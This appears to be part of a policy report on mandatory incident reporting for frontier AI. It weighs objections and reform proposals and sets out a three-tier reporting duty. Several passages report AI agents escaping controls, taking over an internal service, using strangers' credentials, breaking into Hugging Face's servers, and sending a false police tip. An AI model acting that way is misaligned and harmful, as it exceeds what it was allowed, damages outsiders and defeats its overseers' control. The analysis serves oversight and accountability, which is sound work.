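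The drug-trial audit by Jarow and his colleagues partly supports the worry about noise, although the law had not required most of the reports they examined. The existing narrow laws are vague too, as California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" shows. The Forum's fear about sharing is easier to address. If the duty depends on the event rather than on whom the developer has told, a company does not avoid it by withholding information from its peers.

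A more practical difficulty is that a thorough report of how an agent escaped also shows how to repeat the escape, and it may reveal how a company trains its models. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. That requirement doesn't protect the agency's own files, which would be an attractive target if they described unrepaired flaws. Developers could send the technical details separately or withhold them until the flaw is fixed.

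Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. This fear has become more realistic. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and said that developers are responsible for attacks by their models in testing as well as in service. In Australia, a review after the Medicare breach recommended that the government consider both compulsory incident reporting and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. If both measures became law, a developer might have to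 give the authorities evidence that could be used to prosecute it.

The most serious objection is that a wide duty could reward companies for testing less. Developers have to report the failures they find, so they can report fewer by not looking for them. Suppose the developers in the invented example respond to the widest duty by searching less, and notice 10% of harmless failures instead of 30%. The authority would receive 36 reports, still far more than the 4.5 it gets under the narrowest duty. But the developers, who are the ones able to repair the systems, would know about only 36 of their own failures, down from 72.

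Arnold and Llerena would counter this with minimum standards for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies aren't worse off for having looked for problems. Without a requirement to monitor, a wide reporting duty could do more harm than good.

California's legislators narrowed SB 53 by amending it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

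### Proposals for reform

GovAI proposes the broadest set of changes. It recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
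- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and see that the whole industry hears the lessons.

Several of these address problems that wider coverage alone would not solve. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Better tracing would have let it alert OpenAI.

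Arnold and Llerena would have an agency set the triggers and revise them over time. They think companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk: unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The agency could drop a type of event once everyone understood it. They also think a duty can cover more events if companies have to report less about each, so they would limit only the most burdensome disclosures to narrow categories of event. However, an agency with this power could narrow the triggers as easily as widen them.

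Delaney and colleagues focus on internal use before anything has gone wrong. They would have a developer write a risk report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue that this use was safe. The report could usually cover only the most capable or most dangerous model. Signs of a threat from the company's own staff would go to regulators in confidence. An authority would learn from such reports what a model could reach inside the company, which would help it judge a later incident, but it would not learn from them that an incident had happened.

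Ortega's regime would define incidents broadly enough to include near misses but would cover only systems already in public use. Developers would report events that weaken the safety argument they wrote before release. He wants to avoid burdening developers whose systems pose no national security threat, and to increase the requirements as systems become more dangerous. In the invented example, his regime could produce at most 50 reports, however low its threshold.

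| Proposal | Phases it covers | What prompts a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | All | An incident or near miss | Many more reports to sort and investigate |
| Arnold and Llerena | All, including models that are never released | Events that an agency lists and revises | Depends on the agency's judgement and independence |
| Delaney and colleagues | Internal use | A new or riskier model, not an event | No warning of a sudden failure |
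| Ortega | After release | An event that weakens a safety argument | Misses training and testing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Any, for precursors | A member's decision to share | Leaves out non-members and victims |

Most of these proposals place the duty on developers, though others often hold the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers revealed others. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Matias and Zhang argue that independent reporting is urgent for open models, which anyone can run without the developer's knowledge.

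A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require outside evaluators themselves to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so its effect on coverage would depend on what it replaced. Several bipartisan bills would make incident reporting compulsory, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

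### Safe harbours and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

The 1974 crash near Dulles led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots have a strong incentive to use it. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection has conditions:

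- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident;
- it did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

NASA removes the pilot's name and returns a dated receipt, which the pilot can produce if the FAA later opens a case. The FAA also cannot use the report itself in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It can still act on other evidence, such as radar data. The scheme does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

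If Congress copied these terms for AI, they would protect less than developers might hope. A break-in that damaged somebody else's systems would resemble an accident, and possibly a crime, so the protection would mainly cover failures that the developer had contained. A company that runs millions of tests would also find it hard to go five years without a violation. Removing the company's name would achieve little, because there are so few frontier developers that anyone who read about hundreds of agents attacking a platform for AI models would know whose they were.

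The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline that discloses its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and fixes the cause can normally avoid a penalty. This rewards companies for looking for problems, which addresses the objection about testing less. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and suggests protecting developers from any legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. That protection should not cover liability for the incident itself, or a company could defeat a victim's claim by reporting the incident. A reasonable compromise would bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs.

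### A duty in three tiers

A legislature could avoid choosing between a wide duty and a manageable one by asking for different amounts of detail at different speeds. One version would have three tiers, with deadlines that are only illustrative:

- **Immediate notice:** if an agent enters, alters or misuses anything that belongs to an outsider, the developer tells the authority and the outsider within 72 hours of finding out.
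- **Later report:** if an agent gets past a control but affects nobody outside, the developer explains how within 30 days, whatever the phase.
- **Periodic totals:** for near misses that its safeguards contained, the developer sends quarterly counts by type, together with the number of runs.

The definition of a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) would suit the later reports, since it covers development, evaluation and use, whether or not outsiders are affected. The agencies also advise organisations to set severity criteria in advance, but leave further work on severity scores for the future. Until there is an agreed score, asking whether an agent affected an outsider is a simpler way to decide what is urgent. For the later reports, Eurasia Review proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment,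 the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

Three events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would fall into different tiers.

| Event | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Immediate notice | The agents took over an outsider's servers |
| 5 July: responders discover that agents control an internal software service | Later report, due by 4 August | The agents got past a control, but the service was OpenAI's own |
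| 27 June: a monitor raises an alert and staff let the test continue | Periodic total, if no agent had yet got past a control | Staff saw no need to stop |

Neither of the two earlier events would have produced a report before the breach. The report on the internal service would have arrived three weeks too late, and the June alert would only have been counted in a quarterly total. The May episodes, in which agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, would have provided the useful warning. They affected an outsider, so OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face within 72 hours of noticing them. If OpenAI noticed the 13 May episode that day, Hugging Face would have known by 16 May, eight weeks before the breach.

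The immediate tier would include some trivial events. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went to spam and misled nobody, but Anthropic would have had to report it within three days of finding it. That seems acceptable, since a two-line notice takes little effort to write and lets the recipient discard the false information. In the invented example, if only the harmful failures affected outsiders, the authority would receive 20 urgent notices a year and could deal with the other 180 more slowly.

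Developers would have some incentive to call a control failure a near miss and include it only in the totals. The authority could require a full report whenever the same type of near miss occurred several times in a quarter, or whenever a later incident happened in the same way. It would also need to audit a sample of the logs, because a company that reports no near misses in a million runs may have excellent safeguards or may not be checking for near misses.
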